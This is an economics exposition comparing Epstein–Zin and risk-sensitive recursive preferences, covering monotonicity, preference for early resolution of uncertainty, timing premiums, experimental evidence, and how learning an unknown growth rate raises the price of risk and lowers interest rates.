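| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime value if the coin lands badly | 3.000 | 2.995 |
| Lifetime value if it lands well | 4.646 | 4.414 |
| Epstein–Zin value before the toss | 3.451 | 3.485 |
| Risk-sensitive value before the toss (θ = 1) | 3.517 | 3.472 |

A person with Epstein–Zin preferences picks plan B, even though plan A is better whichever outcome occurs. The power certainty equivalent deducts more for risk when future utility is low. It takes 0.37 off the average future utility of plan A and 0.22 off that of plan B. Plan A has lower future utility because it gives the person more consumption today, but today's consumption doesn't enter the certainty equivalent, so nothing offsets the larger deduction.

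The risk-sensitive person avoids this at every θ. Because constants pass through, today's utility can go inside the expectation:

V_t = −βθ log E_t exp( −(U_t + βV_{t+1})/(βθ) )

The person is maximising the expectation of an increasing function of lifetime value, and a plan that does better in every state must win.

Plan B loses by only 0.005 in the bad state of that example, but the problem can be large when the risk is death. In their paper on household finance, Bommier and colleagues consider someone who divides their wealth between today and a second period that they may not live to see, with savings growing by a factor of 1/β. If they were sure to survive, they would save 49 percent (at β = 0.96), which makes consumption equal in both periods. If they were sure to die, they would save nothing. Saving more than 49 percent is therefore a mistake whether or not they survive. Yet with ψ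 = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and a 10 percent chance of survival, the Epstein–Zin solution is to save 91 percent. As the chance of survival approaches zero, they save nearly everything.

### What can be said for Epstein–Zin

Economists usually don't want risk premiums to drift just because everyone gets richer, which is the main argument for scale invariance and a good one. A model in which risk aversion nearly doubles over a century, as with ψ = 1.5 above, is hard to fit to long runs of data. Scale invariance also simplifies the mathematics. Montrucchio and Stanca show that value can be written as current consumption times a function of the economy's state, so one can solve for that function and ignore the level of consumption. Tallarini notes that if everyone has the same scale-invariant preferences, a single representative agent can stand in for the whole population.

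The argument for scale invariance is weaker for individual lives. Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand write in their 2016 slides that "we cannot 'scale' death." *Recursive Preferences and the Value of Life. Theory and Application to Epidemics* (2024) shows formally that when lifespans are uncertain, scale invariance requires an EIS above 1 and risk aversion (γ) below 1. Most economists would want γ well above 1.

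One can also question monotonicity itself, because it compares finished lives as if the person had known from the start how the coin would land. Someone on plan A spends the first period not knowing whether they will get 1 or 7, and neither finished life includes that uncertainty. If living with uncertainty matters in its own right, a plan can be better in every state and still not be the better plan. This is a reasonable defence of the person who chose plan B, but a much weaker defence of someone who is about to die and saves 91 percent of their wealth.

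Monotonicity also does not guarantee that households save more as they become more risk averse. Bommier and Le Grand (2019) published a proposition that risk-sensitive households do so, provided that high income today makes high income tomorrow more likely. Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, found a counterexample that meets all of its assumptions. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025) raise a problem for both recursions. People whose risk aversion is far enough above 1/ψ violate what the paper calls stochastic impatience, the preference for a lottery that pairs the larger prize with the earlier date over one that pairs it with the later date. Pairing the larger prize with the earlier date widens the gap between the good and bad outcomes, which a sufficiently risk-averse person dislikes.

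In practice the two recursions often give similar answers. According to the 2016 slides, they gave quantitatively close results in a life-cycle model of US households with ψ = 0.5, and the failure of monotonicity had little effect. So the choice between them matters most when ψ is far from 1 and either consumption grows a great deal or the person may die. For a learner with log utility, the two are equivalent, since each θ corresponds to one γ.

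| | Expected utility | Risk-sensitive | Epstein–Zin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | β and u | β, u and θ | β, γ and ψ |
| Certainty equivalent of future value | Mean | Exponential | Power |
| Risk aversion and EIS | Tied: γ = 1/ψ | Separate, but risk aversion varies with consumption unless u is log | Separate and constant |
| Adding a constant to period utility | No effect | No effect | Changes choices, unless ψ = 1 or γ = 1/ψ |
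| Rescaling all consumption | No effect if u is a power function or log | Changes choices, unless u is log | No effect |
| Monotone | Yes | Yes | Only if ψ = 1 or γ = 1/ψ |
| Special cases | | θ = ∞ is expected utility; log u is Epstein–Zin with ψ = 1 | γ = 1/ψ is expected utility; ψ = 1 is risk-sensitive with log u |

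## Preferences over when uncertainty is resolved

Two plans can pay the same amounts on the same dates with the same odds, but differ in when people find out what they will get. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) builds a theory of choice in which people may care about this difference. In an example from *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014), everyone knows consumption in periods 0 and 1, and a fair coin determines whether it will be high forever or low forever from period 2 on. Under Kreps and Porteus's theory, people may care whether the coin is tossed in period 1 or period 2.

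Most reasons for wanting an early toss concern income. Someone who learns in January what they will earn in June can adjust their saving in between. But here the coin determines consumption itself, so nobody can act on the news, and anyone who wants the early toss simply prefers to know sooner. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) call this a "pure psychic preference".

### Why earlier news is worth more

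Let X be a random amount of utility that arrives at date 2, and ignore utility at dates 0 and 1. Under expected utility, the value at date 0 is β E_0(βX) if the person learns X at date 1, and β E_0(β E_1 X) if they learn it at date 2. Both equal β² E_0 X by the law of iterated expectations, the same rule that made the estimate m_t a martingale.

Under the risk-sensitive recursion, the scaling rule Q_θ(kV) = k Q_{θ/k}(V) gives

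Known at date 1: V_0 = β Q_θ(βX) = β² Q_{θ/β}(X)

Known at date 2: V_0 = β · β Q_θ(X) = β² Q_θ(X)

In the second case the person learns nothing at date 1, so the value at that date is a sure number and loses nothing more to risk. When β is below 1, θ/β is larger than θ, so the person judges the early news with a milder penalty. It remains to show that a milder penalty means a higher certainty equivalent. Take θ' > θ and let a = θ/θ', which is below 1. Since x^a is concave,

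E exp(−X/θ') = E [exp(−X/θ)]^a ≤ [E exp(−X/θ)]^a

and applying −θ' log to both ends gives Q_θ'(X) ≥ Q_θ(X), with equality only if X is certain. So the person prefers to know early, and at β = 1 they don't care.

Suppose X, paid at date 2, is 0 or 10 with equal odds, θ = 5 and β = 0.9. If the toss happens at date 2, the certainty equivalent is 2.83, and discounting it twice gives 2.29. If the toss happens at date 1, the value at that date is 0 or 9, the certainty equivalent is 2.70, and discounting it once gives 2.43. Expected utility gives 4.05 in both cases.

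Under recursive risk-sensitive preferences, a person who learns at date k about a payoff at date n judges it with penalty θ/β^(n−k). Under the discounted-sum objective, which puts the discounting inside the exponential, the penalty is θ/β^n whenever the news comes. That person is indifferent to timing, but would break their plans if they applied the objective afresh at a later date. More generally, Kubler and colleagues note in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* that, for general choices, standard models can't combine time consistency, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to timing. They also give conditions under which all three hold in a saving and portfolio problem, and find that quantitatively reasonable departures from those conditions cause surprisingly little inconsistency.

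### The condition for Epstein–Zin

A person with Epstein–Zin preferences prefers early resolution if γ > 1/ψ and late resolution if γ < 1/ψ. One can see this from a general test in Stanca (2023), *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, who credits it to Tomasz Strzalecki. Suppose the certainty equivalent comes from a utility function φ over future value, and let A(x) = −φ''(x)/φ'(x) be its curvature. People prefer early news when

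β A(βx + y) ≤ A(x)

for every future value x and period utility y. The left side is their aversion to a gamble over x once they have discounted it and added it to y, which is how they meet the gamble when the news is early.

With an exponential φ, A is 1/θ everywhere and the test reduces to β ≤ 1. With Epstein–Zin preferences on the additive scale v_t, A(x) = k/x, where k = (γ − 1/ψ)/(1 − 1/ψ). If ψ > 1, x and y are positive and the test holds whenever k ≥ 0, which means γ ≥ 1/ψ. If ψ < 1, the signs of x, y and k all flip and the condition on γ is the same. Unlike the risk-sensitive person, someone with ψ ≠ 1 and γ > 1/ψ wants early news even at β = 1, because adding the sure utility y lowers A.

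### What a signal is worth to a learner

People learn about the economy's average growth rate gradually, from data that are each only slightly informative, so the result has to cover partial news as well as news that settles the question at once.

A signal at date 1 never lowers the plan's value, because the entropic certainty equivalent satisfies a version of the law of iterated expectations. Let Y be the certainty equivalent of X after the person sees a signal. Then Q_θ(Y) = Q_θ(X), since averaging exp(−Y/θ) over signals gives the average of exp(−X/θ). With the signal at date 1, the plan is worth β² Q_{θ/β}(Y), which is at least β² Q_θ(Y) = β² Q_θ(X), its value without the signal. In the example, a signal that is right three times out of four raises the value from 2.29 to 2.32.

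The stakes are much bigger for growth. Suppose the learner with ten years of data has A_t = 0.1, σ = 2.2 percent, log utility, γ = 10 and an annual β of 0.976, and that an oracle could announce μ next year without changing consumption on any date. Solving the recursion for both cases gives a loss from uncertainty about μ equivalent to 0.49 in log consumption if the data reveal μ gradually and 0.37 if the oracle announces it. The learner would therefore give up about 11 percent of consumption for ever to hear the announcement. With γ = 2 they would give up 1.3 percent, and with γ = 1 nothing.

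These preferences also make the person averse to revisions in beliefs, which is how learning comes to affect risk premiums.

### The timing premium

Is 11 percent believable? Epstein and colleagues asked a similar question about the long-run risk model that Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron published in 2004, one of the best-known uses of Epstein–Zin preferences in finance. Monthly consumption growth in that model has a small component, x_t, which fades slowly:

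log(C_{t+1}/C_t) = m + x_t + σ ε_{t+1}

x_{t+1} = a x_t + φσ η_{t+1}

The shocks ε and η are independent standard normal draws, m is a constant, and φ is now just a number that sets the size of the shocks to x. The agent learns x_t and C_t month by month. The thought experiment offers to reveal the whole future path of consumption next month, at the cost of a fraction π of consumption in every period. The largest acceptable π is the timing premium. With ψ = 1 and x starting at zero, it is

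π = 1 − exp[ −((γ − 1)/2) × β²σ²/(1 − β²) × (1 + φ²β²/(1 − βa)²) ].

This formula reflects a deduction for risk that is 1 + β times as large when news arrives gradually as when it all arrives next month. At a monthly β of 0.998, learning everything next month removes almost exactly half of the deduction. For other values of ψ, Epstein and colleagues computed the premium numerically.

| Consumption process | γ | ψ | Timing premium |
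|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent growth | 7.5 or 10 | 1 | 20% or 27% |
| Persistent growth | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Persistent growth and changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent growth | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent changes in probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

Epstein and colleagues find the numbers for persistent processes implausible. "Why should I give up 25 percent", they ask, to learn something earlier that one can't use? They admit that this is introspection and that other people may see it differently. I think most readers will side with them, though people are also bad at imagining a lifetime of consumption risk. <br>

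Anxiety about waiting does not explain a preference for early resolution in recursive models. Anxiety would make a gamble more unpleasant the longer people had to wait for the result, so they would become more willing to take it as the date approached and would change their plans, which recursive preferences rule out. Kreps and Porteus suggested that the preference for early news might reflect planning decisions that the model leaves out. This is reasonable, but nobody has a concrete explanation of why those decisions would be worth a quarter of lifetime consumption.

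Setting ψ close to 1/γ makes the premium small, but when γ is 7.5 or 10, this puts ψ far below 1 and the model gets the level or volatility of interest rates wrong. Andreasen and Jørgensen (2020) instead changed the period utility function so that the attitude to timing no longer depends only on γ and ψ. Their model matches the returns on stocks and bonds with γ = 5, but they conclude that these preferences explain asset prices because of a strong attitude to timing, not because they separate γ from ψ. *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty* (2019) lets risk aversion fall as a gamble moves further into the future, and its model explains the return on stocks without an extreme taste for early news.

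Ai, Bansal and colleagues (2024) show in *An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty* that the gain from slightly earlier news is a measure of the taste for early resolution multiplied by the variance of future value. The gain has the same form under the risk-sensitive recursion. For a normal payoff with variance s², the early plan in the date-2 example beats the late one by β²(1 − β)s²/(2θ). A mild taste for early resolution can therefore produce a large premium when future value is very uncertain, as it is when growth is persistent or its rate is unknown.

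### What people choose in the laboratory

Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, ran an experiment with real consumption because early news about money could help people plan. The 61 participants, mostly students in Berlin, came to the laboratory three times, with one week between the first two visits and four weeks between the last two. On each of the last two visits, they spent 90 minutes divided between watching YouTube and moving sliders on a screen, a task designed to be dull.

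Meissner and Pfeiffer measured how much YouTube time people would give up to learn early how much work they faced. A coin toss decided whether each participant would do 5 or 85 minutes of dull work in the final session. Participants made 14 choices between tossing the coin at the end of the first session and tossing it at the start of the last. Across these choices, the experimenters varied how much work in the middle session came with the late toss.

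The average premium was 4.52 percent of expected consumption, and the median was zero. About 59 percent of participants had a premium below 2 percent, about 15 percent had one above 10 percent, and none strongly preferred to learn late.

The average premium in this experiment is about what the asset-pricing parameters predict. An Epstein–Zin person with ψ = 1.5 and no discounting over the five weeks would give up 4.2 percent if γ = 10, and 5.9 percent if γ = 7.5. Meissner and Pfeiffer call the average considerably lower than the premiums above 20 percent in asset-pricing models, but that isn't a fair comparison, because one coin over five weeks is a different risk from a lifetime of consumption.

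The theory fits individual choices much less well. Meissner and Pfeiffer used participants' other choices to estimate each person's γ, ψ and β, then calculated the premium the theory predicts for that person. For the group as a whole, γ and 1/ψ were both about 0.29, which implies indifference to timing. Across individuals, the predicted premium had no significant relation to the actual one. Noise in the estimates would weaken a true relation, but the published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), reports a negative correlation, which is harder to explain by noise.

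Results from other experiments differ from this one and from each other. In *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?*, most subjects preferred early resolution, and the types that should prefer it under Epstein–Zin were 20 to 50 percent more likely to choose it. In *Let Me Dream On*, which used real lottery tickets, a substantial number preferred a later draw, mainly because they looked forward to the thrill. Subjects in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024) mostly chose to learn an unknown value gradually and an unknown probability all at once. Kreps and Porteus's theory doesn't allow for that difference, which could matter for learners because a growth rate is a value and the chance of a disaster is a probability.

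Market prices are more favourable to the theory. *Identifying Preference for Early Resolution from Asset Prices*, by Ai and colleagues, finds evidence of a preference for early resolution in the prices of stock index options before Federal Reserve announcements. Schlag, Thimme and Weber find that stocks whose uncertainty resolves late return over 5 percent a year more than stocks whose uncertainty resolves early. These tests measure the attitudes of the investors who set prices, who may not be typical.

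### Can it pay to ignore information?

d'Addona (2018), in *Rational Ignorance in Long-run Risk Models*, argues that an agent with these preferences would do better to commit never to learn the trend in growth, x_t. The agent holds the same assets and consumes the same amounts as everyone else. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, d'Addona finds that ignorance is worth a 43 percent rise in lifetime consumption. The gain is 35 percent with ψ = 1, and 12.6 percent in another calibration with γ = 2.

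This can't be right if only the information changes, since a signal never lowers value when γ > 1/ψ. The case ψ = 1 shows that the consumption process changes too. In the informed agent's deduction for risk, d'Addona multiplies the variance of trend shocks by 1/(1 − βa)², which is about 1,100, because each shock affects growth for years. In the ignorant agent's deduction the multiplier is 1/(1 − a²), or about 18. That would be correct if each month's growth were independent of the last, but growth is persistent whether or not the agent observes the trend. Epstein and colleagues made this objection to an earlier version of the argument.

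The job with one coin toss for life was worth 2.83, and the job with a new toss every morning was worth 4.75. d'Addona's calculation is like assuming that the worker can turn the first job into the second by covering their eyes during the toss, when they would learn the result on the first payday. Similarly, the ignorant agent sees current consumption and could infer a good deal about the trend from it. When d'Addona has the agent skip one month's news and then resume learning, the consumption process stays the same and the agent is worse off.

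D'Addona measured something closer to a dislike of persistence. Stanca calculates that, with ψ = 1, the agent in the long-run risk model would give up 30 percent of their wealth at γ = 7.5, and 40 percent at γ = 10, to remove all persistence from consumption growth. Stanca also proves that risk-sensitive and Epstein–Zin agents who like early news still prefer the daily coins to the single coin, even though the single coin gives them more information. In the laboratory, Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, found that subjects on average avoided correlation between outcomes at different dates. But Stanca calculates that a γ of only about 1 to 1.2 is enough to match the subjects' choices.

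A learner who ignores growth data is in the same position as the worker. μ is already fixed, so ignoring the evidence only delays finding out what it is. Some models give the learner a higher value by treating the current estimate m_t as the truth, a shortcut known as anticipated utility. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues find that, for someone averse to long-run risk, welfare is much lower when the uncertainty is taken into account than under the shortcut. The shortcut gives a higher value because it assumes that the estimate will never change, even though the next observation will change it.

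## Learning a fixed but unknown growth rate

When the EIS is 1, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues derive an exact formula for the value of a consumption stream with an unknown growth rate. The formula holds for any γ, so it covers the risk-sensitive recursion with log utility and, at γ = 1, expected log utility. The set-up is the running example, where σ is known and m_t and A_t summarize beliefs about μ.

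### Solving the recursion

The algebra is shortest with value in units of consumption, J_t. Let z_t = log(J_t/C_t). Subtracting log C_t from both sides of the ψ = 1 recursion gives

z_t = −[β/(γ − 1)] log E_t exp( −(γ − 1)(z_{t+1} + g_{t+1}) )

The level of consumption has dropped out, so z_t can depend only on beliefs, meaning m_t and A_t. Since A_t follows a schedule that the person knows in advance, a natural guess is

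z_t = a_t + b m_t

where b is a constant and a_t changes only with the date.

Write s_{t+1} = g_{t+1} − m_t for the surprise in growth, which is normal with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + A_t). Growth is then m_t + s_{t+1}, and the next estimate is m_t + s_{t+1}A_t/(1 + A_t). Putting both into the guess,

z_{t+1} + g_{t+1} = a_{t+1} + (1 + b) m_t + [1 + bA_t/(1 + A_t)] s_{t+1}

This is normal, so its exponential certainty equivalent is its mean minus (γ − 1)/2 times its variance. The recursion says that a_t + b m_t equals β times that certainty equivalent, whatever m_t happens to be. The terms in m_t must therefore match on their own, which requires b = β(1 + b), or

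b = β/(1 − β)

With this b, the variance of the surprise term simplifies to σ²(1 + A_t/(1 − β))²/(1 + A_t). What is left of the recursion says that a_t is β times a_{t+1}, minus β(γ − 1)/2 times this variance. Substituting forward, period after period, gives

a_t = −((γ − 1)/2) Σ β^(j+1) σ² (1 + A_{t+j}/(1 − β))²/(1 + A_{t+j})

with the sum running over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

To return to period utility log C_t, divide log J_t by 1 − β:

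V_t = log C_t/(1 − β) + βm_t/(1 − β)² + a_t/(1 − β)

The terms in log C_t and m_t are the expected log utility solution, with the estimate in place of the true growth rate. The entire deduction for risk is in a_t. Setting A_t to zero at every date gives the solution for someone who knows μ.

### One surprise, two losses

In the quarterly calibration that Collin-Dufresne and colleagues use, β is 0.994 and b is about 166. Suppose a learner has 40 quarters of data, so A_t = 1/40, and growth comes in one percentage point below the forecast. Consumption is then permanently one point lower, which lowers log J by one point. The learner also cuts their estimate of quarterly growth by 1/41 of a point, which, multiplied by 166, lowers log J by another 4.0 points. The total fall in log J is five times what it would be for someone who knew μ.

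The certainty equivalent penalises the square of the combined loss. The consumption loss and the revision come from the same surprise, so a bad quarter always lowers the learner's estimate of growth too, and the variance of the combined loss is 25 times that of the consumption surprise. If the two were independent risks, it would be 17 times as large.

Someone with expected log utility suffers the same five-point loss in the bad quarter, because b doesn't depend on γ. But at γ = 1 the deduction a_t is zero, so the prospect of such a loss doesn't lower value in advance.

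### The price of risk

Attitudes to risk show up in asset prices through the stochastic discount factor, D_{t+1}. This is what a person would pay today for one extra unit of consumption in a particular state next period, divided by the probability of that state. The price of an asset is then the expected value of D_{t+1} times its payoff. Under Epstein–Zin preferences,

D_{t+1} = β (C_{t+1}/C_t)^(−1/ψ) (J_{t+1}/M_t)^(−(γ − 1/ψ))

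where M_t is the certainty equivalent of J_{t+1}. Consumption is worth more in states where there is less of it. If γ > 1/ψ, it is also worth more in states where the future looks worse.

With power utility, γ equals 1/ψ and the last factor disappears, leaving D_{t+1} = β exp(−γg_{t+1}). What the person has learned about μ then affects the pricing of next period's risks only through the predictive distribution of next period's growth. (Lifetime power utility is actually minus infinity under these beliefs when γ = 10, but the one-period prices are still well defined.)

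With ψ = 1, the solution for J gives

log D_{t+1} = a term fixed at date t − γ g_{t+1} − (γ − 1) b m_{t+1}

The price of risk is the standard deviation of log D_{t+1}. In this model it is also the expected excess return on a claim to all future consumption, per unit of standard deviation. Growth and the new estimate move together, so their standard deviations add:

Price of risk = γσ√(1 + A_t) + (γ − 1) × β/(1 − β) × σA_t/√(1 + A_t)

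The part beginning with γσ is the usual reward for bearing risk in next period's consumption. Not knowing μ hardly affects it, because √(1 + A_t) is close to 1 after a few years. The small effect that remains depends partly on the length of a period. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also solved the model in continuous time in a 2013 working paper, where this part is just γσ.

The rest of the formula is the reward for bearing the risk of a revision. It is the product of the person's extra aversion to risk in future value, the effect on log J of a permanent change in growth, and the standard deviation of the next revision. The general expression for the extra aversion is γ − 1/ψ, which is zero under both expected log utility and power utility because γ = 1/ψ.

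In the running example, with ten years of annual data, A_t is 0.1, σ is 2.2 percent and β is 0.976. In the bad year, consumption growth is 4.4 percentage points below the estimate.

| | Expected log utility (γ = 1, ψ = 1) | Power utility (γ = 10, ψ = 0.1) | Risk-sensitive with log utility (γ = 10, ψ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual price of risk if the person knows μ | 0.022 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Annual price of risk after ten years of data | 0.023 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
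| Value of an extra unit of consumption in the bad year, compared with a year that matches the forecast | 1.05 times | 1.55 times | 6.7 times |

The power-utility person and the risk-sensitive person would pay the same for insurance against the bad year if they knew μ. After ten years of learning, the risk-sensitive person would pay more than four times as much. The lost consumption is the same, but the bad year also makes them more pessimistic about every later year.

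### How the numbers fall as data arrive

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues calibrated the model to US consumption per head from 1929 to 2011. They set γ = 10 and assumed that the learner started with no information about μ and now has an estimate that happens to be right. The quarterly σ is 1.35 percent, more than half of the 2.2 percent annual figure, because the annual data are averages over the year, which smooths out some of the variation.

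| Quarters of data | Standard deviation of beliefs about μ, % a quarter | Annual price of risk, ψ = 1 | Annual price of risk, power utility | Interest rate, ψ = 1 | Interest rate, power utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.21 | 1.267 | 0.273 | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.672 | 0.271 | 2.4% | 16.7% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.472 | 0.271 | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.371 | 0.270 | 3.2% | 16.8% |
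| 800 | 0.05 | 0.321 | 0.270 | 3.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean known | 0 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 3.5% | 16.8% |

The figure of 1.267 is easy to check. After 40 quarters, A_t = 0.025 and √1.025 = 1.0124. The reward for consumption risk is 10 × 0.0135 × 1.0124 = 0.137, and the reward for revision risk is 9 × 165.7 × 0.0135 × 0.025/1.0124 = 0.497. Together they come to 0.634 a quarter. Over a year, expected returns quadruple and standard deviations double, so the annual figure is twice as large, or 1.267.

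A power-utility investor with the same data would need a γ of about 46 to demand the same price of risk. The expected excess return on a claim to all future consumption is about 3.5 percent a year, compared with 0.7 percent if everyone knew μ.

After a century of data, the learner's estimate of μ is probably within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth, yet the price of risk is still 37 percent higher than it would be if μ were known. This is because the multiplier on A_t, (γ − 1)β/(1 − β), is 1,491 with these parameters. A_t has fallen to 0.0025 by then, but the product of the two is 3.7, which is 37 percent of γ = 10. With power utility the multiplier is zero, and ignorance of μ stops mattering almost as soon as the data start to arrive. For a long time this was the standard argument for leaving parameter learning out of asset-pricing models.

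Learning also lowers the interest rate. Someone who fears bad news about growth wants safe assets, so in equilibrium the rate has to fall until they are content to hold none. After ten years of data the rate is 0.8 percent, compared with 3.5 percent if they knew μ. Under power utility, rates are nearly 17 percent because the EIS is 0.1. Someone with such a low EIS strongly prefers smooth consumption and expects to be richer later, so only a very high rate stops them from borrowing.

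Long-term bonds offer some protection against downward revisions to estimated growth. When growth disappoints, the learner lowers the estimate m_t, the interest rate falls by the same amount, and existing bonds rise in price. Investors therefore accept a lower return on them. After ten years of data, the five-year yield is 0.28 points below the short rate. After a century, the gap is only 0.03 points.

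### When the EIS is not 1

At ψ = 1 total wealth is always C_t/(1 − β), so news about growth never changes the price of the consumption claim relative to consumption. A higher growth rate raises expected consumption, which raises the price, but it also raises the interest rate, which lowers the price, and the two effects cancel. If ψ is above 1, the first effect is larger, so good news raises the price-consumption ratio. Returns are then more volatile than consumption growth, and the risk premium is higher.

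This case has no closed-form solution, so the working paper solves it by working backwards from a distant date at which the person has learned μ. With γ = 10, changing ψ from 0.5 to 2 raises the extra aversion γ − 1/ψ only from 8 to 9.5. But after 100 years of data, the part of the price of risk that comes from revisions is almost twice as large with ψ = 2 as with ψ = 0.5. When ψ is above 1, asset prices rise relative to consumption as uncertainty falls, and higher prices are more sensitive to the growth rate. Revisions therefore get smaller over time, but a revision of a given size moves prices more. When ψ is below 1, this sensitivity falls over time.

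Belief revisions also create long-run risks when consumption is not fixed in advance. *Parameter learning in production economies* (2024) shows this in a production economy where an agent with Epstein–Zin preferences learns the unknown parameters that govern technology.

### Anticipated utility

Many models of learning avoid these calculations by using anticipated utility, the shortcut that treats the current estimate as the truth until the next update. In the running example, this replaces the learner's value with the known-mean solution evaluated at m_t:

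z_t = [β/(1 − β)] × [m_t − (γ − 1)σ²/2]

David Kreps set out the idea in *Anticipated Utility and Dynamic Choice* (1998), using a game against a randomly chosen Stanford MBA student that has a 1 percent chance of ending after each round. Players learn about their opponent as they play, so a full Bayesian would need to decide in advance how to respond to every possible history. Even with two moves each, there are more than a million histories after ten rounds. It is much easier to form a view of the opponent, play the best response to that view, and revise it later.

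Savers and investors face the same difficulty, because each unknown parameter adds at least one variable to the problem. This difficulty is less severe than it used to be. In *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, Ma and Zhang (2026) study a saver who doesn't know the probabilities that govern income, returns and discounting. They prove that a unique optimal plan exists under full Bayesian learning and give an efficient way to compute it.

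The best-known defence of the shortcut is Cogley and Sargent (2008), *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*. They computed the exact Bayesian decision rule for several problems in which people smooth consumption without knowing the transition probabilities, and compared it with anticipated utility and with a model in which people know the probabilities from the start. Anticipated utility came closer to the exact rule, and the model with known probabilities gave the wrong price of risk.

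These results are for time-separable utility, where the shortcut leaves out the least. With expected log utility, it gives exactly the right value in the running example because a_t is already zero. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1, it leaves out the whole reward for revision risk. It then gives a price of risk of 0.270 and no gap between long and short interest rates, however little data the person has. With ten years of data, it understates the price of risk by a factor of nearly five.

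To measure what the shortcut leaves out, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues calculated the share of wealth a learner would give up to have μ fixed at the learner's current estimate. The table also gives the permanent cut in a known growth rate that would cause the same loss.

| Quarters of data | Welfare cost, % of wealth | Equivalent cut in known growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53 | 1.8 |
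| 100 | 29 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 17 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 800 | 5 | 0.1 |

After ten years of data, the cut is 1.8 percentage points, equal to the economy's entire growth rate. So a learner who expects growth of 1.8 percent a year is as badly off as someone who knows that average consumption growth is zero. By comparison, a person who knew μ would give up only about an eighth of their wealth to remove all the remaining risk in consumption.

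The 53 percent overstates what the learner would give up for information about μ. An oracle could announce μ but could not set it to the current estimate, because μ already has a value, which may be low. With the same parameters, the learner would give up about 17 percent of consumption to hear the announcement next quarter. That is more than the 11 percent in the annual example because σ is higher here. Most of the 53 percent comes from the risk that μ is low, and learning μ sooner does not change its value.

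The cost is much smaller for a person with moderate risk aversion. The log of the remaining share of wealth is proportional to γ − 1, so with γ = 2 the cost after ten years falls from 53 percent to 8 percent of wealth. The price of risk would then be 0.165, still three times its value when μ is known.

Under anticipated utility, people also make a new plan every quarter and abandon it the next. Many people may behave this way, but the assumption is harder to accept in a model whose investors are supposed to price every risk they face.

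### Do extreme growth rates drive the result?

A normal distribution is unbounded, so the learner gives some probability to an economy that shrinks by 5 percent a year forever. Because the exponential certainty equivalent weights bad outcomes heavily, a few implausible values of μ may account for most of the effect of uncertainty about μ, as fat tails can when σ is unknown.

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues tested this by restricting the growth rate to between 0 and 1 percent a quarter, or about 0 to 4 percent a year. Under Bayes' rule, a value with zero probability stays at zero. Within the limits, the rule multiplies the same bell curves as before, so m_t and A_t follow the same updating rules, though m_t is no longer exactly the average of the person's beliefs. This version has no closed form, so they solved it numerically, and they report that the results are essentially unchanged. They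 conclude that the results depend on the permanent revisions rather than the extreme values.

For someone with a lot of data, ruling out negative growth rates changes almost nothing. After 100 years, the estimated growth rate is 0.45 points a quarter and the standard deviation of beliefs is 0.07, so zero growth is more than six standard deviations away.

The limits should matter more after ten years, when zero is only 2.1 standard deviations below the estimate. They exclude just 2 percent of the probability, but the certainty equivalent weights that part heavily. Suppose again that an oracle will announce μ next quarter. With γ = 10, the certainty equivalent weights each possible μ by exp(−1,500μ), which moves the centre of the bell curve to −0.23 percent a quarter, outside the limits. With the oracle, imposing the limits reduces the welfare cost of not knowing μ from 43 percent to 30 percent.

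The working paper supports the same conclusion, using a higher σ of 1.65 percent, limits of −0.3 and 1.2 percent a quarter, and values of ψ above and below 1. The price of risk starts at about 1.15 and then falls. Without limits, the formula for ψ = 1 gives 1.55 after ten years. The working paper attributes the low early figures mainly to the limits, and finds that their effect is negligible after about 100 quarters.

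So the price of risk of 0.371 and the welfare cost of 9 percent after a century of data don't depend on extreme growth rates, but the corresponding figures after a decade, 1.267 and 53 percent, probably do to some extent. Few people would start with no idea of how fast economies grow, and the ten-year figures are probably too high for anyone who is already sure that their economy won't shrink forever.

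## Learning that fades and learning that does not

If the average growth rate is constant, a learner's uncertainty about it shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and the price of risk falls towards its known-mean level, 0.270 a year in the quarterly calibration above. But average growth may shift over the decades. Old data then become less informative, the learner's uncertainty stops shrinking, and the price of risk stays above 0.270.

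### A constant growth rate

If μ is constant, value depends on the date as well as on the estimate, because someone with less data faces larger revisions. In the solution z_t = a_t + b m_t, the date enters through a_t, which satisfies

a_t = β [ a_{t+1} − ((γ − 1)/2) σ² (1 + A_t/(1 − β))²/(1 + A_t) ]

This equation gives today's a from next quarter's, so the calculation starts at a distant date, when the person is assumed to know μ, and works back to the present one quarter at a time. Each step back shrinks any error from this assumption by a factor of β. Assuming that the person learns μ for certain after a century makes the log welfare loss after ten years only about 1.5 percent too small.

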